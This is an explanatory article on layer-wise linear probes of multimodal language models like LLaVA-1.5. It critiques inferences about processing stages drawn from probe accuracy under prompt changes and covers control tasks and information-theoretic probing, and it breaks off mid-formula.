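# Layer-wise probes of multimodal models: what they show and what they cannot explain

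## What does a layer-wise probe measure in a multimodal model?

Layer-wise probes are small classifiers that researchers train on a neural network's internal states, one for each layer, to find out what information can be read from that layer. Probing changes neither the network's weights nor its computation. In a multimodal model, which here means a language model that takes an image and text as input and produces text, probes can locate the layers at which facts about the image become easy to recover.

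In *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, Yu and Lee (2025) trained probes to tell dog breeds apart at different layers of three multimodal models. From the probes' accuracy at each layer, they inferred that the models work in stages: early layers take in the image, middle layers combine it with the wording of the question and settle on an answer, and late layers put the answer into the requested form. How well the accuracy curve supports that inference depends on what a probe measures, which depends on how information travels through the model.

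### From picture to answer

LLaVA-1.5-7B is a convenient example because its weights are public and many researchers, including Yu and Lee, have studied it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built the LLaVA-1.5 models in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* by connecting an existing image encoder, CLIP, to an existing language model, Vicuna, with a small network. Suppose a user gives the model a photograph of a beagle and asks whether the image shows an animal.

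The software crops the photograph to a square, scales it to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. The CLIP encoder then turns each patch into a vector. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) reports that this encoder has 24 layers of its own. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* that every patch in such an encoder can draw on every other patch, so the vector for the beagle's ear may already reflect the rest of the dog. Much of what we would ordinarily call seeing therefore happens before any layer that a probe on the language model measures.

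The connecting network converts each patch vector to a vector of 4,096 numbers, the same length as the language model's word embeddings. The original LLaVA did this with a single matrix multiplication, written $H_v = W Z_v$ in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023); LLaVA-1.5 uses two layers with a nonlinear function between them. The resulting 576 image tokens do not correspond to words. Neo and colleagues note that decoding them through the model's vocabulary at this point yields nothing meaningful.

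A lookup table turns each text token into a vector of the same width. The full input consists of a marker that opens the user's turn, the image tokens, the question, and a marker that opens the model's turn. The last token belongs to that final marker, a piece of formatting that is identical for every photograph and question.

All these vectors now pass through 32 transformer layers. After each layer every position holds an updated vector, its hidden state. Leaving out some normalisation steps, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the update for position $i$ at layer $\ell$ as

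$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the layer's attention module and $f_i^{\ell}$ the output of its feed-forward network.

The attention module computes a weight for each position in the sequence and takes a weighted sum of information from those positions. The feed-forward network works on one position at a time. This makes attention the only part of the model that moves information between positions, so any information about the beagle at a text token must have come through attention.

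A mask prevents each position from drawing on later ones. Since the image precedes the question, information can pass from image tokens to question tokens but not the reverse, as *What's in the Image?* (2024) notes for LLaVA-1.5. The hidden states at the image positions are therefore the same whatever the user asks. Any processing that depends on the question has to take place at the text positions, and only the last token can draw on the whole input.

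The plus signs in the formula matter too. A layer does not replace the hidden state but adds to it, so the state after layer 20 equals the input embedding plus everything that 20 attention modules and 20 feed-forward networks have written at that position. Information from layer 3 can linger at layer 20 although nothing in between has touched it. (Later layers can also cancel it or bury it under larger additions.)

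After layer 32, the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by a matrix with one row per vocabulary item and converts the resulting scores to probabilities. If the model answers correctly, "yes" gets the highest probability.

### The classifier and its accuracy curve

A linear probe has the same form as that final step, with a different set of outputs. For hidden states of width $d$ and a task with $N$ classes, the probe at layer $\ell$ computes

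$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W^{(\ell)} h^{\ell} + b^{(\ell)}\right)$$

where $W^{(\ell)}$ is an $N \times d$ matrix and $b^{(\ell)}$ a list of $N$ offsets. Each breed gets one row of the matrix. The probe multiplies the hidden state by that row, entry by entry, and sums the products to get a score for the breed; the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

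Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p_y$ over the training images, where $p_y$ is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct breed $y$. A probe that assigns equal probability to each of 100 breeds has a loss of about 4.6, and one that assigns the correct breed a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.7. The loss is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and differences between layers should not come from the starting values of $W$ and $b$.

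The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on test images not used in training. With 100 equally common classes, random guessing gives a chance level of 1%. If some classes are more common than others, always naming the most common one scores higher than 1%, so that score becomes the baseline. Repeating the procedure at every layer gives 32 accuracies. Layer-wise studies base their conclusions on the curve of these accuracies against depth.

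The curve for the last token starts at chance because the token's vector is identical for every photograph before layer 1. Any information about the photograph that a probe recovers after layer 1 must therefore have reached the token through attention. It may have come directly from the image tokens or, in later layers, through the question's tokens, but a last-token probe does not show which.

There is a complication, which goes back to the paper that introduced the method for vision networks. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, pointed out that a network cannot create information about its input as it goes along. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $Z$ carries at most as much information about $X$ as $Y$ does:

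$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

Yet in their experiment on ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they measured. Their explanation was that deeper layers put the information into a more convenient form. (The starting figure exaggerates the contrast somewhat. To keep the probes small they pooled each channel over the whole image, which left the probe at the input with three numbers to work from.)

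In a multimodal model, the inequality holds for all positions taken together but not for a single position. The last token can gain information about the beagle from layer to layer because attention brings it in from other positions. A rising last-token curve therefore combines the effects of new information arriving at that position and of earlier information being rearranged there, and the curve alone cannot separate them. The representation can also change while the curve stays flat. Each layer's probe has its own weights, so two neighbouring layers can reach the same accuracy while encoding the breed along quite different directions.

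### What "lightweight" and "model-agnostic" mean

Yu and Lee describe their approach as "lightweight", and the parameter count supports this. For LLaVA-1.5-7B and a task with 100 classes, one probe has $4{,}096 \times 100 = 409{,}600$ weights and 100 offsets, or 409,700 parameters. Probes for all 32 layers have about 13.1 million parameters, less than 0.2% of the roughly seven billion in the model. The model runs once per image and prompt, and that run produces the hidden states of all layers. Storing the last token's states from all 32 layers for 30,000 images takes about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The probes can then be trained on an ordinary computer without running the large model again.

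In *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) say the main drawback of linear probing is that it needs labelled data and separate classifiers. Yu and Lee took their dog images from ImageNet, which is already labelled, but a study of a property that nobody has labelled yet would have to create its own labels.

"Model-agnostic" means that the procedure works on different models with little new code. LLaVA-1.5 feeds 576 image tokens to its language model, LLaVA-Next about four times as many, and Qwen2-VL a number that varies with the image's resolution. A last-token probe works the same way on all three, because each model has a last token with one hidden state per layer. The researcher has to look up little more than the number of layers, the width of the hidden state and the prompt template.

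Probing leaves a model unchanged but requires access to its hidden states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that black-box deployments often withhold these states. If a company offers a model only through an interface that returns text, outsiders cannot probe it.

The word "interpretable" may confuse readers who know the wider literature on explaining machine learning. It appears in the full name of LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a widely used method that hides parts of an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to those changes. LIME needs only inputs and outputs, so it also works on closed systems. It can show which region of a photograph affected the answer, but not how the model represented that region. Barez and colleagues stress that two models with identical outputs may compute them quite differently,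 and a black-box method cannot tell such models apart.

### From word vectors to multimodal models

Alain and Bengio called their classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network. According to Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), Köhn and a group led by Gupta had already used the idea in 2015, when they trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Studies of translation systems and sentence embeddings followed, and between 2016 and 2019 language researchers catalogued many properties that probes could recover.

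Alain and Bengio mostly probed for the same classes that the network had been trained to predict, so there was little doubt that the network used information about them. Language researchers later probed a translation system's hidden states for parts of speech, which the system had not been trained to output, so whether it relied on that information became an open question.

The first multimodal studies also used this second kind of target. Lin and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Dahlgren Lindström and others on linguistic properties in joint embeddings of images and captions, and a 2022 study by Salin and others on how vision-language models merge images and text. Yu and Lee trained each probe with one fixed question, the anchor prompt, and then tested it on hidden states from reworded questions.

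### Four claims that one accuracy figure can suggest

Suppose a probe at a middle layer identifies beagles and most other dog breeds far above chance. Saying that the model "knows" the breed at that layer could mean at least four claims, which need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that some procedure, however elaborate, could recover it. Alain and Bengio illustrate the weakness of this claim by comparing a picture of a lion with a printout of raw image data for the same lion. The printout contains more information, but a person deciding whether to run would want the picture.

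A stronger claim is that the information is decodable, meaning that a simple probe can extract it. The dog-breed probes' success on new images supports both presence and decodability. However, a probe with 409,700 adjustable numbers may owe part of its score to its own capacity to learn, which researchers check with control tasks that use random labels. The probe may also rely on something that is merely correlated with the label. For example, if most huskies in a dataset stand on snow, the probe can identify them by the snow.

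A still stronger claim is that the model uses the information, so that changing it would change the output. In the dog-breed example, the question was whether the image shows an animal. The answer is yes for both a beagle and a husky, so the model can answer correctly without using the breed. Evidence of use has to come from interventions such as patching, attention knockout and steering, in which researchers alter the model's internal processing and measure the effect on the output.

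Neo and colleagues replaced the image tokens at an object's location and their immediate neighbours, about 33 of 576 tokens on average, with an average token. LLaVA-1.5 then failed to mention the object in about 72% of the descriptions in which it had previously named it. They had already discarded images in which the model named the object even after noise covered it, so the model probably wasn't guessing from the background. The result is good evidence that the model used something in the replaced tokens, but it does not show which property of the object mattered.

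The strongest claim is that we know the mechanism, meaning which components read the information, what they compute from it, and how the result reaches the output. The standard example, from text-only models, is the induction head, an attention component that continues repeated patterns. An earlier head marks each position with the token that came before it, and the induction head uses these marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed. In 2025, Lin and colleagues still described extracting such task-specific circuits from multimodal models as an open problem.

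These claims do not always imply one another. A model can use information that no linear probe can decode, because its later layers are nonlinear. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is absent, and even weaker evidence that the model does not use it. A hidden state may also keep information that no later layer uses, and a probe will decode it just as easily. Yu and Lee's conclusion that certain layers reason about the answer is a claim about use, and arguably about mechanism, but the accuracies supporting it measure decodability.

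## Why might a probe fail when the prompt changes?

Yu and Lee's anchor prompt asked whether the image showed an animal and called for a "yes or no" answer. After training the breed probes on hidden states from this prompt, they tested them on three kinds of prompt variant. Lexical variants changed a word but kept the meaning. Another variant asked about a plane instead of an animal, and an output-format variant asked for "1 or 0". From the accuracy curves, Yu and Lee divided the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 into four stages: visual grounding (layers 1 to 4), integration of the image with the wording (5 to 11), semantic reasoning (12 to 15) and answer formatting (16 to 32). They ran the same tests on LLaVA-Next and Qwen2-VL.

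When Yu and Lee replaced "show" with "feature" in the anchor prompt, the accuracy of their breed probe at layer 13 of LLaVA-1.5 dropped by about 40%. They took this as a sign that the layers leading up to it combine the image with the wording of the question. To infer a layer's function from a drop in accuracy, they have to assume that a probe fails only where the model is processing the changed words. There are good reasons to doubt this assumption, but nobody seems to have published a critique or replication of the study, so these reasons have yet to be tested on the original models.

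### How a probe can fail on intact information

A simplified example has two breeds and hidden states of only two numbers. Under the anchor prompt, every beagle has the state (1, 0) and every husky the state (-1, 0). A probe with the weights (1, 0.8) multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results, and classifies the dog as a beagle if the score is positive. Beagles score 1 and huskies score -1, so accuracy is 100%.

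The weight of 0.8 is the random value it had at the start of training. Gradient descent adjusts a weight in proportion to the number that the weight multiplies, and that number was zero for every training image, so the weight never changed. The convexity of the loss doesn't prevent this, because the training loss is the same for every value of this weight.

Now suppose that a reworded prompt changes the states to (1, 2) and (-1, 2). The scores become 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 and -1 + 1.6 = 0.6. Both are positive, so the probe classifies every dog as a beagle and accuracy falls to 50%, even though the two breeds are still the same distance apart. The mean of the new states is (0, 2), and subtracting it from each state restores the original states and accuracy.

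The same thing can happen with many breeds. If a new prompt adds a fixed vector $\delta$ to the hidden state of every image, the probe's score for breed $k$ changes from $s_k$ to

$$s_k' = s_k + w_k \cdot \delta$$

where $w_k$ is the row of weights for that breed. The added term is the same for every photograph. If it is much larger for one breed than for the others, that breed wins whatever the picture shows. A sign of this would be wrong predictions that pile up on a few breeds, which Yu and Lee could check from data they already have.

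In the two-number example, one coordinate holds the breed and the other holds the wording, and nothing combines them. The layer would still count as integrating image and text under Yu and Lee's criterion. Integration in any interesting sense would require the change of wording to affect images differently, so that $\delta$ varied from photograph to photograph. Accuracy could fall whether or not $\delta$ varied.

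In real hidden states, few directions stay perfectly constant over thousands of photographs, so training will constrain most weights at least weakly. But Yu and Lee trained every probe on a single prompt, so training constrained the weights least along the directions in which a change of wording shifts the last token's hidden state. The example probably exaggerates an effect that occurs in any probe trained this way.

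### Failures of transfer in text-only models

In text-only models, as in the two-breed example, a probe's signal can survive while its decision rule fails. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) examines probes trained on a base model to detect harmful requests. On two successor models, the probes ranked harmful requests above harmless ones about as well as on the base model, although the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35°. (A 35° rotation leaves about 82% of the separation along the old direction.) But a score threshold chosen on one dataset did not transfer to another. In the two-breed example, the beagle still scores above the husky, and moving the threshold from 0 to 1.6 would repair the probe.

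Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answer was correct, and scored them on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the best possible ranking. For Llama-3.1-8B and datasets with short answers, a middle-layer probe scored 0.63 when the training and test data came from the same source, and 0.32 when the training data came from a single dataset with a different task. Probes trained and tested separately on each dataset could still do well, so Stacey and colleagues concluded that the information was still present but its relationship to the hidden states had changed. They also found that probes reading a single token, as Yu and Lee's do, transferred less well than probes that averaged over the whole response.

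In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's hidden states at one of nine numbered sentences and trained a probe to identify the sentence. The trained probe did worse when they edited the text or the numbering, but they explicitly decline to treat this as evidence that the information was absent. They also note that removing the sentence labels shortens the input, so that edit changes two things at once. Yu and Lee's switch from "yes or no" to "1 or 0" may have the same problem if the two phrases split into different numbers of tokens, because the last token would then be at a different distance from the image.

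Subtracting the mean won't repair every failure. Probes that separate true statements from false ones often break down when someone inserts the word "not", and Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, worked out why. They approximate the hidden state of a statement about topic $i$ as

$$a = \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu_i$ is the mean state for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for true statements and -1 for false ones, and $p$ is +1 for affirmative statements and -1 for negated ones. True and false affirmative statements therefore differ along $t_G + t_P$, and negated ones along $t_G - t_P$. If the vectors $t_G$ and $t_P$ have equal length, these two directions are at right angles, and a probe aligned with the affirmative direction picks up nothing from negated statements. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe gets them backwards. Subtracting $\mu_i$ changes neither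 result. When Bürger and colleagues trained on both kinds of statement, they recovered $t_G$, which separated true from false in both with an AUROC of 0.98. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance.)

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) traced this failure through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on that kind of sentence from layer 4 onward. On negated sentences, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers. An AUROC of 0 means that the hidden states separate true from false sentences perfectly but the probe has the labels reversed, so the information was still decodable in the layers where the transferred probe did worst. Poulis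 and colleagues attribute the reversal to early-layer probes picking up surface features. At layer 7, the negation-dependent direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more.

Yu and Lee found this pattern with their lexical variants, a fall followed by a recovery deeper in the network. In the truth experiments, it came from a change in which direction dominated. A longer context can have a similar effect. According to *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a direction can mark information as factual at the start of a conversation and the same information as non-factual at the end. The reversal affected information relevant to the conversation but mostly not generic information, so a single shift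 of all states could not explain it.

Researchers disagree about how much of a transfer failure comes from the probe and how much from the model. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), switching to a minimal prompt lowered one kind of probe's AUROC by 8.1 points, about twice the average 4.1-point gap between probes used on their own model and probes transferred to another. The paper suggests that the strongest probes rely on features that predict well but are brittle. If Yu and Lee's probes do the same, part of the drop at layer 13 reflects the cues those probes happened to find. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) instead proposes that transfer to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. This would somewhat support Yu and Lee, since differences between layers would then reflect real properties of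 the model, but those differences would still be in what layers represent and would not show what each layer does.

### Flat curves in the early layers

In layers 1 to 4 accuracy stayed roughly stable when the prompt changed, and Yu and Lee inferred that these layers encode the image without regard to the question. But a probe that starts near chance has almost nothing to lose. Suppose that chance is 1%, and that a new prompt lowers accuracy from 3% to 1.2%. On an axis that runs from 0 to 100% the two curves would look identical. A fairer comparison is the share of above-chance accuracy that survives:

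$$R = \frac{A_{\text{variant}} - c}{A_{\text{anchor}} - c}$$

where $A$ is accuracy and $c$ is chance. In this case $R = 0.2/2 = 0.1$, so the new prompt has destroyed nine tenths of what the probe could do.

Yu and Lee describe the rise in accuracy at layers 1 and 2 as "subtle" and give no value for it in their text. A low starting level would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that image information reaches the question's tokens before it reaches the last position. Qwen2-VL may be different, because Yu and Lee call its accuracy at the first layer high. If they mean high in absolute terms, a floor effect cannot explain the stability there.

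Stability in layer 1 would be unsurprising, even if the probe's accuracy were well above chance. Before that layer's attention module runs, the last token and the image tokens have the same vectors under every prompt. Replacing one word of the question with another that takes up the same number of tokens changes one term in each weighted sum that attention computes. The image tokens' contributions keep their relative proportions, and only their total weight changes slightly, because all the weights must add up to one. The last token therefore receives nearly the same information about the breed whichever word the user chose. This would happen in any network with this layout, whether or not its early layers specialise in vision. Stability from layer 2 onwards would be more informative, because the other text tokens have by then absorbed some of the changed wording too.

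### Breed, answer and late recovery

The answer to the anchor prompt is "yes" for every breed, so a breed probe doesn't measure the model's decision about the question. Its failures are at most indirect evidence that the decision has changed the hidden state.

Yu and Lee's variant that asks about a plane shows how indirect the evidence is. The answer for every dog photograph is now "no". If a late layer encodes the answer, the switch from "yes" to "no" should move all the states in roughly the same way, as in the two-breed example. The lasting drop in accuracy that Yu and Lee observed would be expected on their account, but also if the last token merely retained a trace of the word "plane".

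Their account is better supported in the last few layers. The last token's final state determines the model's next word, so it has to differ between a prompt that leads to "yes" and one that leads to "no" or "1". But the architecture doesn't establish at which layer the difference begins, or whether the layers before it were reasoning.

With lexical variants, accuracy began to recover around layer 14, which Yu and Lee take as a sign that the model is converging on the correct decision. But the decision doesn't involve the breed, so this convergence doesn't by itself explain why the breed probes became more accurate. The explanation most favourable to their interpretation is that both wordings lead to "yes", so the states become more alike and the old probe fits again. But information about the breed may also have remained at the last token, along directions that the middle-layer probes didn't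 use, as with the negated sentences in Llama. Or the last token may have lost this information and then regained it from the image tokens or the question's tokens.

The output-format variant is similarly ambiguous. When the prompt asked for "1 or 0", accuracy rose in layers 12 to 15 and then declined, so Yu and Lee placed semantic reasoning in those layers. But the rise could be the start of the recovery that the lexical variants also show, which stops early when the states begin to prepare different output tokens. That would produce the same curve without a reasoning stage.

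Yu and Lee kept only images that the model answered as expected under both prompts. This was sensible, because otherwise a drop in accuracy might just reflect wrong answers to the new question. But under any one prompt, all the remaining images share the same answer, so nobody can use them to separate the answer from the wording. The filter also discards the model's mistakes, which rules out comparing right and wrong answers to the same prompt, an obvious way to look for the layer where a decision goes wrong.

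The model answered correctly on every filtered image behind the 40% drop at layer 13, which also counts against a strong reading of the curves. Correct answers did not require the information at that layer to be in a form the probe could decode.

### Three models that differ in too many ways

LLaVA-Next differs from LLaVA-1.5 in image tokenization, instruction data and the base model's pretraining corpus, but its curves were much the same. Yu and Lee concluded that these three factors have little effect on where the stages fall. Qwen2-VL's curves differed, most visibly in the format test, where accuracy rose from layer 10 to layer 20. Yu and Lee attributed the difference to the architecture of Qwen2-VL's base model.

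But Qwen2-VL also differs from LLaVA-1.5 in those three respects, and in its tokenizer. Singling out architecture requires assuming that Qwen2-VL's choices in these matters made no difference because LLaVA-Next's made none. One comparison cannot support such a general claim. LLaVA-Next also changed several factors at once, and their effects may have offset each other.

Some of the contrast also depends on whether position is measured by layer number or as a fraction of total depth. Qwen2-VL has 28 layers and LLaVA-1.5 has 32. The supposed reasoning stage starts at almost the same relative depth in both, 10/28 (36%) and 12/32 (38%). It ends at 71% in Qwen2-VL and 47% in LLaVA-1.5, so the difference in the stage's length still needs an explanation.

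*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) makes a closer comparison, between LLaVA-1.5 and a version of LLaVA-Next, also called LLaVA-1.6. Both models have the same image encoder and 32 layers, but they differ in language model, training mix and number of image tokens. The share of predictive information in the final layer that was unique to the text was similar in both, averaging 82.0% in one and 80.7% in the other. This agreement is useful because the pattern held despite all these differences. A disagreement would be much harder to interpret. To test architecture properly, researchers would need to train models that differ only in their base language model, keeping the image encoder, the connecting network and the instruction data fixed. The base models would also need comparable pretraining.

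### Tests that would separate the explanations

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) states the strongest inference that each experimental contrast permits, and counts a failed detection as evidence only against the instrument that failed. The table below treats a drop in breed accuracy the same way. Three columns give explanations that concern the breed, and the last gives Yu and Lee's claim that certain layers determine the answer.

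| Test | The last token no longer carries the breed | All states have shifted equally | The breed has moved to other directions | The layer settles the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refit the breed probe on each variant | Accuracy stays low | Accuracy recovers | Accuracy recovers | No clear prediction |
| Recentre the states and keep the old probe | Accuracy stays low | Accuracy recovers | Accuracy recovers little, if at all | No clear prediction |
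| Train on many prompts and test on a new one | Accuracy is low for wordings that remove the breed | Accuracy is high | Accuracy is high only if some direction carries the breed under all wordings | No clear prediction |
| Probe for the answer itself | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | The answer becomes decodable around layers 12 to 15, in either output format |

Refitting is the most informative single test of whether the breed is still there. It requires one more run of the model over the training images for each variant, and then 32 new classifiers. If the refitted curves for "show" and "feature" coincided at layer 13, the drop of about 40% would be entirely a failure of transfer. (The new probes would need the same random-label controls as the old ones.)

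Recentring takes even less work. The researcher subtracts the mean state of the variant prompt, adds the mean state of the anchor prompt and applies the original probe. Because this uses no breed labels, any improvement must come from information that the original probe could already read. However, the mix of breeds has to be the same under both prompts, or the difference between the means will partly reflect the breeds. Filtering by correct answer could make the mixes differ.

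Yu and Lee trained their probes on only one prompt so that the text contained no clues about the breed. Training on many prompts would avoid such clues just as well if every breed were paired with every wording. If a probe trained this way also worked on an unseen wording, that would show that some direction encodes the breed regardless of phrasing.

Probing for the answer needs more care than the other tests, because the answer to a given question is the same for every photograph of a dog. If photographs of planes are added but the question stays the same, a probe could appear to find the answer just by telling dogs from planes. Asking both questions, "animal?" and "plane?", about both kinds of photograph solves this, because the correct answer then depends on whether the picture matches the question. Neither the picture nor the question predicts it alone. If a layer only stores the two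 side by side, as in the two-breed example, a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right. A probe that got all four right would be decoding something that exists only once the model has combined the image with the text.

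## How can we separate what the model encodes from what the probe learns?

A refitted breed probe may succeed for reasons that have little to do with the layer under study. A large classifier can memorise which hidden states go with which labels, which also helps on the test set if the same items recur there. The probe can also exploit correlations in the dataset, such as snow in the background of most husky photos. If the question alone reveals the answer, the probe can rely on the question's wording and ignore everything the model has done with the image.

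Sion ran into this third problem when trying to decode the routes that a text-only model had not chosen. A preregistered probe reached a paired accuracy of 0.020, compared with 0.195 for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. Sion then noticed that a probe able to decode the chosen route could identify the unchosen one by elimination. In a redesigned task that controlled for this, accuracy was 0.521, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

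### Control tasks and selectivity

The best-known check on a probe's capacity comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, a language model of the time, for parts of speech. For comparison they built a control task, in which every distinct word received a random tag and kept it wherever it occurred. If "dog" drew the tag "verb", every "dog" in the training and test text counted as a verb. No rule of grammar predicts such tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

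$$S = A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{random}}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The second probe could have got most of its score by memorising, so its high accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo encodes. Low selectivity doesn't prove that the probe memorised, and Barez and colleagues treat it as leaving the question open. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

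Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which gives the probe a shortcut. Even an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors allowed 96.3% accuracy, with a selectivity of 20.6. Differences of a point or less between layers therefore mean very little without a control. Yu and Lee's 40% drop at layer 13 is far too large for this objection to matter much, but it could matter for the "subtle" rise they report in the first two layers.

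Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them. They are hard to apply to photographs because photographs, unlike words, don't recur. If a researcher shuffles the labels of individual photographs, no probe can be expected to do better on new photographs than always guessing the most common label, however much it has memorised, so the control measures chance performance and not the probe's capacity.

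Hewitt and Liang's control task assigns random labels to something that recurs across the data, such as a dog's breed. Suppose a probe is trained to classify dogs as belonging to a large or a small breed. The control labels each of the 100 breeds "large" or "small" by coin toss, then tests the probe on new photographs of the same breeds. If the probe scores 94% on the real sizes and 88% on the random ones, its selectivity is 6 points, and it may well be identifying the breed and memorising a size for each. Using a linear probe wouldn't prevent this, because in 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can split 100 points into almost any two groups. The control doesn't work for the 100-way breed task itself, because shuffling the breeds' names leaves the classes unchanged.

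A more flexible approach is to shuffle labels while holding fixed whichever shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for text-only models, using probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with early states, so a probe could do well by using only a state's position in the chain. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes for the main layers outperformed this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must have used something besides position. The multimodal counterpart would be to shuffle the answers among images that come with the same question. A control probe that still did well would be relying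 on the question.

Hewitt and Liang's use of control tasks assumes that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels, but a representation that makes words easy to tell apart also helps. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which prompts the language model to act as the probe, reports 74.48% on a random-tag task, only 19.80 points below the result for real tags. By that measure, the method was the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

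### The dispute over simple probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes altogether. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label $T$ and a representation $R$, which is the number of bits by which knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$. Any probe $q$ gives a lower bound:

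$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \ \ge\ H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing $R$, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's cross-entropy loss. A lower loss gives a tighter bound, so on this view researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex.

The argument then becomes an objection to probing itself. Alain and Bengio had already pointed out that a hidden state cannot hold more information about the label than the input did. Pimentel and colleagues add that two different sentences will practically never produce exactly the same vectors, so in principle someone could reconstruct the sentence from the vectors. We therefore know, before training any probe, that the vectors hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

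A layer-wise curve can rise even if later layers contain no more information about the image. After the first layer of LLaVA-1.5, the last token's state already contains a weighted mixture of all 576 image tokens, and two different photographs will almost never produce exactly the same mixture. With unlimited precision and a perfect decoder, the breed would be about as recoverable from layer 1 as from layer 32, and the curve would be flat. In practice, numbers have limited precision, so attention can bring in information that no realistic decoder could have found earlier. But the rise that Yu and Lee measured reflects how much more easily a linear classifier can identify the breed from later layers.

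Defenders of linear probes can accept all this and answer that they wanted to measure how easily information can be accessed. The model's later layers are not perfect decoders either. Each attention module and feed-forward network begins by multiplying normalised hidden states by fixed matrices, so a linear probe roughly approximates what the next component can extract in one step. Pimentel and colleagues agree that accessibility is a sensible target but object that nobody had defined it rigorously. The number of layers in a probe is a poor definition, since a network with one hidden layer can represent practically any function if it is wide enough.

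Pimentel and colleagues compared probes on multilingual BERT, a text model, with probes on fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. The best BERT probe reduced it to 0.23 bits, and the best fastText probe reduced it to 0.39. In six of the eleven languages they tested, however, fastText came out slightly ahead. FastText cannot actually contain more information about parts of speech, because the BERT vector determines the word and therefore the word's fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to finite training data, which means that their experiment partly measured how easily a probe could learn the task, even though it was designed to measure information.

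They also ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising, when learning a language involves so much of it. A lookup table with no learned parameters would solve Hewitt and Liang's control task. They propose instead comparing the information in a hidden state with the information that remains after removing the context. However, according to Belinkov, Zhu and Rudzicz later showed that this criterion and selectivity are almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments.

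The case for simple probes is stronger when comparing layers, because the information available to an ideal probe could hardly vary with depth in the way these studies need. But if a simple probe performs better at deeper layers, this shows only that the breed has become easier for that kind of probe to extract, not that the model has worked out the breed.

### Counting the effort in bits

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) directly measure how easily labels can be read from hidden states. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. The more regular the relation between states and labels, the shorter her message can be.

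In what Voita and Titov call the online code, Alice sends a first block of labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to encode the next block, after which they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With $K$ classes and blocks ending at examples $t_1, \dots, t_S$, the total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

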